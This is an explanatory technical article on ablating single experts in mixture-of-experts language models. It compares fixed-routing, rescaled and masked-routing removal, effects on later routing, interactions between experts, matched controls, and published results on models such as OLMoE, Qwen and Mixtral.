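# Ablating individual experts in mixture-of-experts language models

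## What is an expert, and why remove one?

A mixture-of-experts language model is a neural network that predicts text using only part of itself for each token (a word or fragment of a word). Most of its layers contain a set of small networks, called experts, and a router, an even smaller component that scores the experts for each token to determine which few run. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes this design as the dominant way to scale up language models. To learn what one expert contributes, researchers often disable it and measure how the model's output changes. This experiment is called an ablation, and it is easy to read too much into its result.

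### From the transformer layer to the mixture of experts

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token's vector on its own. Both parts compute an update, and the model adds the update to the vector. Herbst and colleagues write this as

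r(l+1) = r(l) + Δr(attention) + Δr(feed-forward)

where r(l) is the vector on entry to layer l. The running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer the model normalises it and multiplies it by a final matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function (exponentiate each score, then divide by the total) turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

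Each component's output is one term in a sum, so an experimenter can remove that term without changing the rest of the layer. Every later layer then receives the altered vector, and may amplify the effect of the removal or compensate for it. Some recent models do more than add each layer's output to a single vector. In DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the residual stream is several vectors wide, and each layer remixes the existing contents as well as adding its own update.

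An ordinary, or "dense", feed-forward block multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix: W₂·ReLU(W₁x), in the version that *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) sets beside its replacement. Every token passes through all of those weights. A mixture-of-experts layer puts N feed-forward blocks in place of the one, and its output is

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the experts i in the top k

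Here x is the vector that reaches the layer for one token, Eᵢ(x) is the vector that expert i computes from it, and gᵢ(x) is the weight that the router gives to that expert. The top k are the k experts with the highest router scores, and y is the update added to the residual stream. The router is usually a single learned matrix that turns x into N scores. The model does not run the experts outside the top k.

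Models differ in how they turn scores into weights. Suppose a layer has four experts with scores 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, and k is 2. Mixtral, a model from Mistral AI, applies the softmax only to the selected scores (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024, *Mixtral of Experts*). The top two experts would get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, which add up to 1. OLMoE, a model whose weights, data and code are all public, applies the softmax to all the scores before selecting (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024, *OLMoE*). The same two experts would then get 0.58 and 0.21, and the other fifth of the weight would go unused. This difference helps determine whether the remaining experts' weights change when one is removed.

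Researchers introduced experts to save computation, not to make models easier to understand. Mixtral stores 47 billion parameters but uses about 13 billion of them for each token. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained a dense model and a 64-expert model with the same number of active parameters on the same data, the 64-expert model reached the dense model's final performance after about a third of the tokens.

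### Shared experts and load balancing

Designers have moved towards more and smaller experts, as *MoRE* (2026) documents across recent large models, partly because this allows more combinations of experts. Choosing 2 experts out of 8 allows 28 combinations per layer, while choosing 8 out of 64 allows about 4.4 billion.

Many models also include shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's scores. A shared expert is meant to learn what all text has in common, such as basic grammar, so that the routed experts can specialize without duplicating one another. The evidence that this helps is mixed. Muennighoff and colleagues found that a layer with 3 of 31 routed experts active plus a shared expert did slightly worse than one with 4 of 32 routed experts active. They point out that the shared version allows only 4,495 combinations of experts, compared with 35,960. The *Mellum2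 Technical Report* (2026) found that a shared expert slowed inference without measurably improving quality. DeepSeek's models still use them. Shared experts matter for ablation because they still process a token that loses a routed expert, so the layer still produces output.

Load balancing deals with a failure that appears early in training. Left alone, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, which then improve and attract still more. When Muennighoff and colleagues switched balancing off, every token in the first layer initially went to a single expert. A second one later came into use, and the rest remained almost idle. The usual remedy is an extra training penalty,

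L = N · Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

where the sum runs over all N experts, fᵢ is the fraction of a batch's tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the share of router probability that expert i receives. With one expert per token, a perfectly even spread gives L = 1, and sending everything to one expert with full confidence gives L = N. OLMoE adds this penalty to its training loss with a weight of 0.01.

The penalty's effect also depends on how much of the data it is calculated over. *Function Over Form* (2026) contrasts a penalty that each processor calculates on its own share of the data with one that pools the counts across all processors. If one processor's share is mostly computer code, the local penalty pushes that code to spread across all the experts. The pooled penalty allows code to concentrate on a few experts, provided other text uses the rest. Alibaba chose the pooled form for its Qwen3 models to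 encourage specialisation, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Another method removes most or all of the penalty and gives each expert a bias, which training raises slightly when the expert is underused and lowers slightly when it is overused. *GLM-4.5* (2025), by a team at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a model trained this way, with a very small penalty kept to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

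Under all of these methods, the number of tokens an expert receives depends partly on the training rule. An expert may process its share of tokens because the penalty pushed the router to send them, even if the model has little need for what the expert computes. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the pressure towards equal use also limits specialisation.

### The models

The same few models recur in ablation work, mostly because their weights are public and the smaller ones fit on modest hardware.

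| Model | Layers | Routed experts per expert layer | k | Shared experts | Parameters, total / active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 47B / 13B |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | 0 | 6.9B / 1.3B |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 24 | 60 | 4 | 4 | 14.3B / 2.7B |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27 (1 dense) | 64 | 6 | 2 | 15.7B / 2.4B |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 0 | 30B / 3B |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46 (1 dense) | 128 | 8 | 1 | 106B / 12B |
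| DeepSeek-R1 | 61 (3 dense) | 256 | 8 | 1 | 671B / 37B |
| Kimi K3 | 93 (1 dense) | 896 | 16 | 2 | 2.8T / 104B |

The row for DeepSeek-R1 gives the dimensions of DeepSeek-V3 because the two models share an architecture (*Assembly of Experts*, 2025). Sources disagree on how many shared experts Qwen1.5-MoE has. *TENP* (2026) and *Rewiring Experts on the Fly* (2025) both list four, while *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) lists one. They are probably counting the same component differently, since one wide feed-forward block can compute exactly what four narrow ones do.

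The last row shows the present scale, using figures from the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), K3 was the largest model with public weights when it came out in July 2026. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has the same total and active size (Metro Libre, *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*). K3 departs from the simple formula above. Its router selects experts by a score plus a correction bias but weights their outputs by the scores alone (*GC-MoE K3*, 2026). The routed experts work on a compressed vector half the usual length.

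The table's figures imply that Mixtral has 256 routed experts in total, Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 and Kimi K3 has more than 82,000. Removing one expert is therefore a very different intervention in each model, and a result from Mixtral may not apply to a model with a hundred times as many experts per layer.

### Ablation and pruning

Two lines of research remove experts, for different purposes. Expert pruning deletes them permanently to make a model smaller and cheaper to run. Engmann and colleagues describe the standard procedure, which is to rank the experts by some statistic of ordinary use, such as how often the router selects them or how large their outputs are, delete the lowest-ranked, and train the remaining model further to recover lost performance. Some methods prune units smaller than an expert. *TENP*, for example, prunes individual neurons inside an expert, scoring each by how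 much it adds to that expert's output.

Ablation is a reversible experiment. Engmann and colleagues set one expert's output to zero at one position in a text, recorded how the model's prediction there changed, and then restored the expert. Other experimenters disable an expert throughout a text or prevent the router from selecting it, and the choice of method affects the result.

A successful pruning run is weaker evidence about what the removed experts did than it may appear. If a model performs well after losing a quarter of its experts and then training for longer, those experts may have been idle, or the remaining ones may have learned to do their work during the extra training. Only measuring the model's performance before that training can distinguish these cases. Engmann and colleagues also point out that pruners rank experts by treating usage statistics from the intact model as predictions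 of what removing an expert would do, and those predictions need their own test.

### How to measure the damage

The most common measure is the loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. If removing an expert lowers that probability from 0.5 to 0.4, the loss rises from 0.693 to 0.916, an increase of about 0.22 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A rise of 0.22 nats in the average loss multiplies perplexity by about 1.25. Both measures respond to small changes, but they average over many tokens, so a model can lose a narrow ability, such as conjugating Latin verbs, while its perplexity on encyclopedia articles hardly changes.

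Task accuracy, the share of test questions answered correctly, is closer to what people care about but much coarser, because it changes only when an answer flips between right and wrong. The logit difference can detect some of the changes that accuracy misses. It is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one, and it equals the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. Suppose a model scores "Canberra" 2 points above "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, which makes it about 7.4 times as probable. If an ablation cuts the margin to 0.5, the ratio falls to about 1.6 while accuracy stays the same. But because the logit difference compares only two answers, it can remain unchanged when an ablation moves probability from both cities to a third word, even though the loss rises.

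Researchers can also measure how much removing an expert changes the network's internal activations. If the other selected experts and their weights stay fixed, removing expert i changes the layer's output by a vector of length gᵢ(x)‖Eᵢ(x)‖, the router's weight times the size of the expert's output. Engmann and colleagues report this length separately from the change in loss, because a large change to the residual stream may not affect the prediction.

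### Why experts look like natural units

To study a dense model in parts, a researcher must first choose the parts. Single neurons are a poor choice because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A mixture-of-experts model is already divided into experts, and the router's scores record which ones ran for each token. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) calls experts "a natural unit of abstraction" for this reason. Herbst and colleagues add that neurons inside experts respond to fewer unrelated things than those in dense blocks. A classifier that reads just one neuron in an expert can often detect a concept, such as a part of speech, nearly as well as one that reads dozens. Researchers still dispute whether whole experts specialise in subjects, tasks or kinds of word.

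Single experts may also be the wrong unit to study. Engineers divide models into experts to save computation, and nothing guarantees that the model's abilities follow those divisions. Each token passes through 128 experts in OLMoE (8 in each of 16 layers) and 384 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. An ability might well belong to a combination of experts across many layers, none of which does anything a person could name. Herbst and colleagues themselves recommend treating descriptions of single experts as tentative and checking them by ablation, among other tests.

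### Necessity and sufficiency

Suppose a model answers a question correctly, then fails after a researcher disables one expert. This suggests that the expert was necessary for this model to answer this prompt, given the method of removal. Bandarkar and colleagues describe ablation as the standard way to verify this kind of necessity. The result does not show that the expert stores the answer. The expert may have helped the model parse the question, or supplied a signal that a later layer uses to look up the fact. Removing it may also have changed the residual stream so much that later layers received inputs unlike any in training. In that case, the disruption would be general, and the model would fail many unrelated questions too.

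A null result is just as easy to misread. If removing an expert changes nothing, the expert may have been irrelevant, or another expert may have been able to do the same work. Suppose experts A and B both write the same information into the residual stream, and either copy is enough. Removing either expert does no harm, but removing both does severe damage, so testing one expert at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters.

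An expert, or a set of experts, is sufficient for an ability if its presence is enough to produce that ability, given the rest of the network. In the example just given, A and B are each sufficient, so neither is necessary. If an answer required A and B to act together, both would be necessary and neither would be sufficient alone. Testing sufficiency takes a different experiment, such as disabling every other routed expert in the layer, or copying an expert's output from a run in which the model succeeds into one in which it fails. Even in these experiments, the attention parts, the shared experts and all the other layers are still at work, so the expert isn't producing the ability by itself.

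## What happens to a token when its expert is removed?

A researcher who disables one expert must also decide how the layer handles tokens that would have gone to it. The other selected experts can keep their routing weights, they can take over the missing weight, or the router can pick a replacement. Ali, Bibi and colleagues point out in *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) that pruning methods usually leave this choice implicit. The choice can double an expert's measured importance, and in some models the wrong one ruins the output.

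### Three ways to remove an expert

Suppose a layer has four experts, A, B, C and D, and runs two for each token. For one token, their router scores are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0. The layer selects A and B and applies the softmax to their two scores, as Mixtral does, so A gets a weight of 0.73 and B gets 0.27. Suppose also that each expert, at full weight, would change the logit difference (the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's) by a fixed amount: +2.0 for A, +0.5 for B, +1.5 for C and −1.0 for D. The layer then adds 0.73 × 2.0 + 0.27 × 0.5, or about 1.60, to the logit difference.

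The simplest way to remove A is to replace its output with zeros and leave the rest of the layer alone, which is called fixed-routing ablation. B keeps its weight of 0.27, and the margin falls to 0.13. The drop of 1.46 is exactly what A contributed. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) defines an expert's contribution this way, with no replacement expert and no change to the other weights.

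A rescaled ablation also drops A, but then divides the remaining weights by their sum so that they add up to one. Only B's weight remains, so it rises from 0.27 to 1. Removing A this way lowers the margin by 1.10, to 0.50.

Masked-routing ablation excludes A before the router selects experts, so the layer runs the router's next choice, C, alongside B. The softmax over their scores gives B a weight of 0.62 and C a weight of 0.38. The margin falls by only 0.72, to 0.88.

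The same expert therefore has an importance of 1.46, 1.10 or 0.72 on the same token, depending on the removal procedure. The sign of the effect can also change. Removing B instead of A lowers the margin by 0.13 under fixed routing, because B contributed weakly to the right answer. But it raises the margin by 0.40 under rescaling and by 0.31 under masking, because B's weight goes to experts that contribute more strongly. A researcher using rescaling or masking could therefore conclude that B was harmful.

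The most direct way to mask an expert is to set its score to minus infinity. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, instead put the score just below the lowest in the layer. They convert the layer's scores to log-probabilities, so that a small constant is comparable across layers, and set the unwanted expert's score to the minimum minus a margin such as 0.01. Then they apply the softmax and the top-k rule as usual. In the example, A's score drops just below D's, the layer selects B and C, and their rescaled weights are again 0.62 and 0.38. The masked expert could still be selected if a researcher disabled so many others that fewer than k active experts remained.

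Bandarkar and colleagues set the removed expert's score to the layer's minimum. They suggest that a hugely negative score would flatten the surviving experts' weights in Qwen3, but it would not, because Qwen3 rescales those weights. After rescaling, the ratio of B's weight to C's is exp(1.0 − 0.5), whatever number replaces A's score. The replacement number matters only in models that do not rescale, where A's leftover score still adds a small amount to the softmax denominator.

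### Models that rescale and models that do not

Mixtral, Qwen3-30B-A3B, GLM-4.5-Air, IBM's Granite 3 models and the 64-expert model Moonlight were trained with router weights rescaled over the selected experts. Moonlight then multiplies the rescaled weights by a constant, 2.446. OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite were trained with the raw softmax probabilities. Fayyaz and colleagues describe rescaling as if every model did it, but Ali and colleagues and *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) both list OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite as exceptions.

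Without rescaling, masked-routing ablation has two versions. In the example, the softmax over all four experts gives A 0.61, B 0.22, C 0.14 and D 0.03, and the intact margin is 1.33. If the mask is applied before the softmax, the softmax spreads A's probability over the other three experts. B and C then get 0.57 and 0.35, and removing A lowers the margin by 0.52. If the mask affects only which experts are selected, B and C keep their original 0.22 and 0.14, and removing A lowers the margin by 1.01.

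Cheng and colleagues measured how much these details matter by disabling the same experts under each procedure. The table shows perplexity on encyclopedia text after they disabled the least active half of the experts in every layer.

| Model | Rescales in training | Intact | Fixed-routing | Rescaled | Masked before softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | no | 10.9 | 799 | 16,073 | 233 |
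| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | no | 9.0 | 17.2 | 258,622 | 45.2 |
| Granite-3.1-3B | yes | 7.9 | 113 | 74.0 | 44.3 |
| Granite-3.1-1B | yes | 9.2 | 256 | 187 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | yes | 8.0 | 11.2 | 11.5 | 10.9 |

In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the fixed-routing and rescaled runs differ only in how the code treats the surviving experts' weights, but their perplexities differ by a factor of 15,000. Rescaling makes the experts' combined output much larger, relative to the rest of the residual stream, than it ever was in training. The excess builds up over 26 expert layers.

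Rescaling can do harm even when few or no experts are missing. If the selected weights originally add up to m, rescaling raises the total from m to 1, however few experts are gone. Cheng and colleagues ran OLMoE with 16 experts per token instead of 8, with all 64 available. Perplexity was 10.75 with the weighting rule used in training and 88.76 with rescaling. A rescaled ablation of one OLMoE expert would therefore mainly measure the effect of rescaling, particularly if the code rescaled the weights for every token in the layer, including tokens that had never used the expert.

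Ali and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using accuracy on nine multiple-choice tests. They deleted half the experts, let the router choose replacements, and varied only the scale of the weights. In all four models they tested, accuracy was higher with the scale used in training. Inflating the weights lowered accuracy by 3.4 points on OLMoE and 4.7 on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Failing to rescale them lowered it by 2.1 points on Granite and 1.7 on Moonlight.

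For OLMoE, Cheng and colleagues got a lower perplexity by masking experts before the softmax (233) than by masking only the selection (352), while Ali and colleagues found masking only the selection more accurate. The two studies used different versions of the model, different sets of disabled experts and different measures, so the better method for OLMoE remains uncertain. If a pruned model masks only the selection, it must keep the deleted experts' rows of the router matrix to compute the original routing weights.

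### What each procedure includes

In the four-expert example, the layer rescales the remaining experts' weights. Each expert contributes its weight times its effect to the margin, so the change in the margin can be split into parts.

| Part of the change | Fixed-routing | Rescaled | Masked-routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost contribution of A | −1.46 | −1.46 | −1.46 |
| Reweighting of B | 0 | +0.37 | +0.18 |
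| Substitution of C | 0 | 0 | +0.57 |
| Total (before rounding) | −1.46 | −1.10 | −0.72 |

Substitution helps here because C happens to promote the right answer. If C's effect were −1.5 instead of +1.5, masking A would cause a drop of 1.85, more than A had contributed. A masked-routing result therefore depends on both the removed expert and its replacement, which can vary from token to token.

Cheng and colleagues' results let us roughly separate these parts in real models. With half of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's experts disabled, filling the vacant places with replacements at their original weights lowered perplexity only slightly, from 17.2 to 16.6. When the same replacements ran with inflated weights, perplexity rose to 45.2, so reweighting caused the extra damage. In OLMoE, replacements at their original weights helped much more, lowering perplexity from 799 to 352. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's shared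 experts may explain part of the contrast, though the models differ in many other ways.

A replacement rarely does the same job as the expert it replaces. Ali and colleagues tested whether surviving experts could imitate deleted ones after fitting a scale and shift to each number in the output. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite and in Moonlight, at most 3 of 832 deleted experts had a survivor that could account for at least 40% of the variation in their output. So when masking an expert does little harm, the usual reason is probably that its output mattered little for that token or that later layers made up for the loss, not that a near-copy replaced it.

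Changing which experts run generally matters more than redistributing weight among them. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports a test of this on a model that always ran eight experts per token. Keeping the router's chosen experts but ignoring its weights raised perplexity by about 50%, while choosing all eight at random raised it by 1,667%. Masking one expert is much milder than random choice, since it substitutes the expert the router ranked next and keeps the other seven. The comparison also covers only how weight is divided among experts, not changes in the total weight, which the rescaling results show are a separate matter.

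Some routers add a correction bias to their scores. In Moonlight, this bias affects which experts run but not how much weight they get. Ali and colleagues note that a newly selected expert can therefore have a higher underlying score than the one it replaces, and so receive more weight. Kimi K3 also separates selection from weighting, so the same could happen there.

### What happens in later layers

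So far the example has assumed that nothing after the layer reacts. In a real model, every later router reads a vector that the removal has altered. Suppose the removal changes the residual stream by a vector δ, and a later router scores two experts, P and Q, by multiplying the stream by the vectors w(P) and w(Q). Ignoring normalisation and anything the layers in between do, P's lead over Q changes by

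(w(P) − w(Q)) · δ

If P held the last of the k places and this change drops its score below Q's, Q runs instead. A small change to the vector can switch a later layer to a different set of weights if the two scores were close.

Suppose P led Q by 0.1, and A's output had contributed 0.2 to that lead. Without A, Q is selected instead of P. If P would have added 0.4 to the margin and Q subtracts 0.1, the switch lowers the margin by another 0.5, so removing A lowers it by 1.96 in total, compared with 1.46 under fixed routing. Under masked routing, C's output might support P just as A's did, in which case the switch would not happen. All three procedures can therefore change later routing, but not necessarily in the same way.

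Fixed-routing ablation normally fixes routing only in the layer under study. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) describes an OLMoE experiment that removes part of the selected experts' input in one layer, keeps that layer's expert selection and routing weights fixed, and lets later layers run normally. To measure the effect of later rerouting, a researcher could record the intact model's expert selection and routing weights in every later layer, then impose them on the ablated run. The difference between this run and an ablated run with normal later routing would be the effect of rerouting. Even with the imposed routing, the later experts receive altered inputs, so their outputs can still change.

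The depth of the removed expert matters in two opposing ways. Engmann and colleagues found that zeroing one expert's output in OLMoE moved the residual stream by an average of 0.0041 in the first layer and 0.1697 in the last, about 41 times as far. But a change in the first layer passes through 15 more routers and can alter which experts they select. A fixed-routing ablation in the last layer cannot cause later rerouting because no routers follow it. In every other layer, the result combines the expert's own contribution with the later layers' response. OLMoE tolerates most early removals.

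The change can also spread through attention to later tokens, which the routers may then send to different experts. Lu and colleagues limit this by intervening only at the last position of a prompt, where the model predicts the answer. Disabling an expert throughout a text lets the change spread from every position where the expert would have been used. When the model generates text, a changed word also becomes part of the input for all later words.

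Hu and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Cheng and colleagues, judge how specialised an expert is by its effect on later routing. Router reassignment is also relevant to attempts to remove knowledge. Bandarkar and colleagues see a sign of reassignment in questions that a model answers correctly only after ablation. SEUF, an unlearning method that Cheng and colleagues mention, stabilises routing while it trains a model to forget.

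Researchers first encountered a related problem in dense models. When they disabled one attention layer, later layers often changed their outputs in ways that partly compensated. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect in 2023, and it is also known as self-repair. Normalisation can explain some of it, because it divides a vector by a measure of its size, so deleting a large component scales up everything that remains. A dense model uses the same feed-forward weights to process the token before and after the ablation. A mixture-of-experts model can compensate in all the ways a dense one can, and it can also use weights that were previously idle.

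### Removing more than one expert

Suppose two redundant experts, E and F, both run for a token, and a later component adds 2.0 to the margin if it receives a signal from either. Zeroing one alone leaves the margin unchanged, but zeroing both lowers it by 2.0. Deleting every expert that seemed useless when zeroed alone would therefore remove the ability that E and F both support.

The interaction between two experts is the cost of removing both minus the costs of removing each alone:

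I(E, F) = cost(E and F) − cost(E) − cost(F)

Here the interaction is 2.0 − 0 − 0 = 2.0. The interaction can also be negative. If the later component needed separate signals from both experts, removing either one would have an effect of 2.0, and so would removing both, so adding the two single effects would count the same damage twice.

The router can create interactions between experts even when nothing later in the model does. Suppose E and F have identical outputs but only E runs, and F has the next-highest score, almost equal to E's. Masking E has almost no effect because F takes over, and masking F has no effect because it was not running. Only masking both reveals their contribution. Fixed-routing ablation would reveal E's contribution here by removing E alone, but it would miss the contributions of both experts in the earlier case, where both ran.

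This can happen without near-copies. In the four-expert example, masking C alone leaves the margin unchanged, and masking A alone lowers it by 0.72. Masking both makes the layer run B and D, with weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and lowers the margin by 1.28, to 0.32. The extra loss of 0.56 occurs because a harmful substitute replaces a helpful one.

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, observed similar interference in a small model they built with 1,024 tiny experts in each of eight layers. They steered tokens towards experts rather than removing experts. Steering towards an expert associated with words about time raised the probability of such words by 567%. When they also steered towards a geographical expert in the same layer, the increase fell to 41%. When the second expert was instead one for numbers, three layers later, the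 increase was still 513%. They attribute the interference to the router, since moving a token towards one expert changes its similarity to every other expert in the layer. Experts in separate layers do not compete for the same places, though a change in an earlier layer can still affect which experts are chosen in a later one.

No one can test every combination of experts. The 6,144 routed experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B make almost 19 million pairs, before counting larger sets, so researchers use approximations. HOPE, a pruning method that Ali and colleagues discuss, estimates interactions between pairs of experts and uses these estimates to choose which set to delete. Other methods use Shapley values, which average an expert's marginal contribution over all the orders in which experts could join or leave. For E and F, the first removal does no damage and the second does 2.0, whichever expert goes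 first, so each gets a Shapley value of 1.0. That credits both fairly, but it would poorly predict the effect of removing only one of them.

### Choosing a procedure and a control

Fixed-routing ablation is suited to measuring what an expert contributed to a particular prediction, given the experts that actually ran. Masked-routing ablation is suited to measuring what the model would lose if the expert were unavailable. This loss matters for pruning and for removing a capability, because a deployed model would send the token to another expert. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) uses a procedure of the second type on several recent models, including Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GPT-OSS-120B. It changes router scores, then recomputes the top-k choice and rescales the weights.

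Rescaled ablation shows how a layer would perform if it skipped an expert and gave that expert's weight to the other selected experts. It makes sense only in models that rescale expert weights in training. Comparing fixed-routing and masked-routing results on the same tokens is often more informative than either alone, because the difference reflects both how much reweighting and substitution make up for the missing expert and any changes in how later layers reroute the tokens.

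A fourth option is to replace the expert with its average output, as the pruning method MoNE does. Later layers then still receive the part of the output that is the same for every token. The remaining damage shows how much the expert's response to this particular token mattered.

Disabling any component disturbs the model a little, so a drop in performance has to be compared with a baseline, usually the effect of removing the same number of experts at random. This baseline is often too weak. When Ternovtsii and Bilak blocked the expert for time words, the probability of such words fell by 34%, while blocking a random expert changed it by 0.0%. But a random expert out of 1,024 would seldom have been running for the test prompts, and blocking an idle expert changes nothing. The comparison therefore shows that the targeted expert affected the output, but not that it mattered more than another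 active expert would have.

A matched control removes experts that the model uses about as much as the ones being tested. On average, one expert in a layer processes a quarter of all tokens in Mixtral, an eighth in OLMoE and a sixteenth in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but individual experts can be far from the average. When Cheng and colleagues zeroed half the experts in Granite-3.1-3B, perplexity was 113 if they chose the least active half and between 11,428 and 93,759 if they chose at random. Someone who compared heavily used experts with rarely used ones might therefore mistake a difference in usage for a difference in function. The closest match is another expert that ran for the same token, in the same layer, with a similar routing weight.

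*What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) compares removing an expert associated with a particular concept with removing a matched expert, using 64 prompts per concept. It finds no reliable difference in how much the model's handling of the concept worsens, and suggests that the model may compensate for one missing expert. For the concept of time, damage was also hard to detect because the model gave the relevant words a probability of 99.98% before the removal. The logit difference would be a better measure in such a case, because it can fall even when the probability barely changes.

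Experts with similar router weights can produce outputs of different sizes. Removing an expert with a large output changes the residual stream more, and might do more damage simply because of that size. An equal-norm control scales the changes being compared to the same length, so that they differ only in direction. Lu and colleagues used this control when they copied an expert's output in Qwen3-30B-A3B from an undisturbed run into a run where they had added noise to the subject of the question. The chosen expert restored 0.46 more of the logit difference than experts with similar router weights did. This advantage fell to 0.19 after they equalised the lengths, so much of it came from the size of the change, but some depended on the direction of the expert's output.

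As a control, Bandarkar and colleagues disable the experts they identified for one fact and ask the model about another. This tests whether the experts matter for one question or for questions in general. If the model gets the second question wrong as often as the first, the experts may help with reading questions or producing short answers, and have little to do with either fact.

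## How much does losing one ordinary expert matter, and do routing statistics predict it?

Removing one ordinary expert usually changes a model's predictions very little. In OLMoE, zeroing the expert with the largest routing weight at a single token increases the loss by 0.01 to 0.08 nats on average, depending on the layer. A few unusual experts do far more damage when removed, and a later section covers them. Pruning the others requires predicting which ones can be removed with little harm, usually from how often and how strongly the model uses each one.

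### The DeepSeekMoE test

An early test appeared in *DeepSeekMoE* (2024), which introduced DeepSeek's design of many small routed experts alongside a shared one. It compared two small models that predicted text equally well, both with a loss of 1.808 on the Pile, a large text collection. DeepSeek's model had 63 routed experts per layer and ran 7 of them for each token, plus the shared expert. The other model followed GShard, an older Google design, and had 16 larger experts, running 2 for each token. For each token, the researchers masked some fraction of the experts with the highest routing probability, then let the router choose from the rest.

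The loss rose faster in DeepSeek's model, and *DeepSeekMoE* concludes that its experts are less redundant. *Mixture of Tunable Experts* (2025) notes that the damage was already significant with one sixteenth of the top experts switched off. But in DeepSeek's model, one sixteenth of the 63 experts is about four, more than half of those the token would have used, and in the GShard model it is one of the two the token would have used. The test therefore measured the loss of half or more of a token's preferred experts, not of one small expert. It also removed a different set for each token, rather than the experts a model uses most overall.

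Two other measurements on the same model are easier to interpret. Disabling the shared expert and running an eighth routed expert in its place raised the loss from 1.808 to 2.414, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.8. Running only the top four routed experts instead of seven gave a loss close to the 1.867 of a weaker GShard model. Dropping the three lowest-ranked of the seven experts at each token, in every layer at once, therefore raised the loss by only about 0.06 nats.

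### Blocking the experts that factual questions use most

*Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how removing experts affects a model's knowledge. It used prompts covering twelve kinds of relation, such as "The capital of Canada is the city of", and scored the models by mean reciprocal rank. Each prompt scores 1 if the model ranks the right answer first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, and the mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores.

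First they restricted which experts could run in every layer of Qwen1.5-MoE.

| Experts running | Right answer in top ten | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Shared only | 3% | 0.01 |
| Top-ranked routed expert only | 0% | 0 |
| Shared and second-ranked | 4% | 0.01 |
| Shared and top-ranked | 82% | 0.59 |
| Shared and top two | 83% | 0.63 |
| Shared and top four (normal) | 85% | 0.63 |

With the shared expert running, the top-ranked routed expert produced nearly all of the improvement, and the next three added little. Similarly, Mixtral's mean reciprocal rank fell only from 0.73 to 0.67 when one expert ran instead of two. OLMoE, which has no shared expert, needed more than one expert. It ranked the right answer in its top ten for 15% to 19% of questions with one expert per layer, and for 81% with three.

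Li and colleagues infer that shared experts handle general work, such as recognising that Canada is a country, while routed experts supply the particular fact. The table is consistent with this but doesn't establish it. The shared expert in Qwen1.5-MoE is as wide as four routed experts, so removing it eliminates at least half of each layer's feed-forward computation. A model might well fail after losing that much computation, regardless of what the removed part did.

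Their other experiment is closer to losing a single expert. For each relation, they blocked the one, five or ten routed experts that the model selected most often. They describe the router as choosing alternatives, so this was probably masked-routing ablation. Averaging their published scores over the twelve relations gives the following mean reciprocal ranks.

| Model | Layers | Shared expert | Intact | Top 1 blocked | Top 5 blocked | Top 10 blocked |
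|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 24 | yes | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| OLMoE | 16 | no | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Mixtral | 32 | no | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Blocking the most-used expert lowered the score by about 0.03 on average in OLMoE and by less in the other two models. The largest proportional drop was on the colours of the insides of fruit, where OLMoE's score went from 0.76 to 0.60.

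The abstract reports a much larger effect, saying that blocking ten experts lowered Qwen1.5-MoE's geography score by 43% and OLMoE's by 76%. The detailed results support only the first figure. On capital cities, Qwen1.5-MoE fell from 0.71 to 0.40, but OLMoE fell from 1.0 to 0.76, a loss of 24%. The 76% appears to be the score that remained. OLMoE therefore lost less than Qwen1.5-MoE on capitals, though it lost more on most other relations. On national languages, for example, OLMoE fell from 0.96 to 0.68, while Qwen1.5-MoE fell from 0.94 to 0.92.

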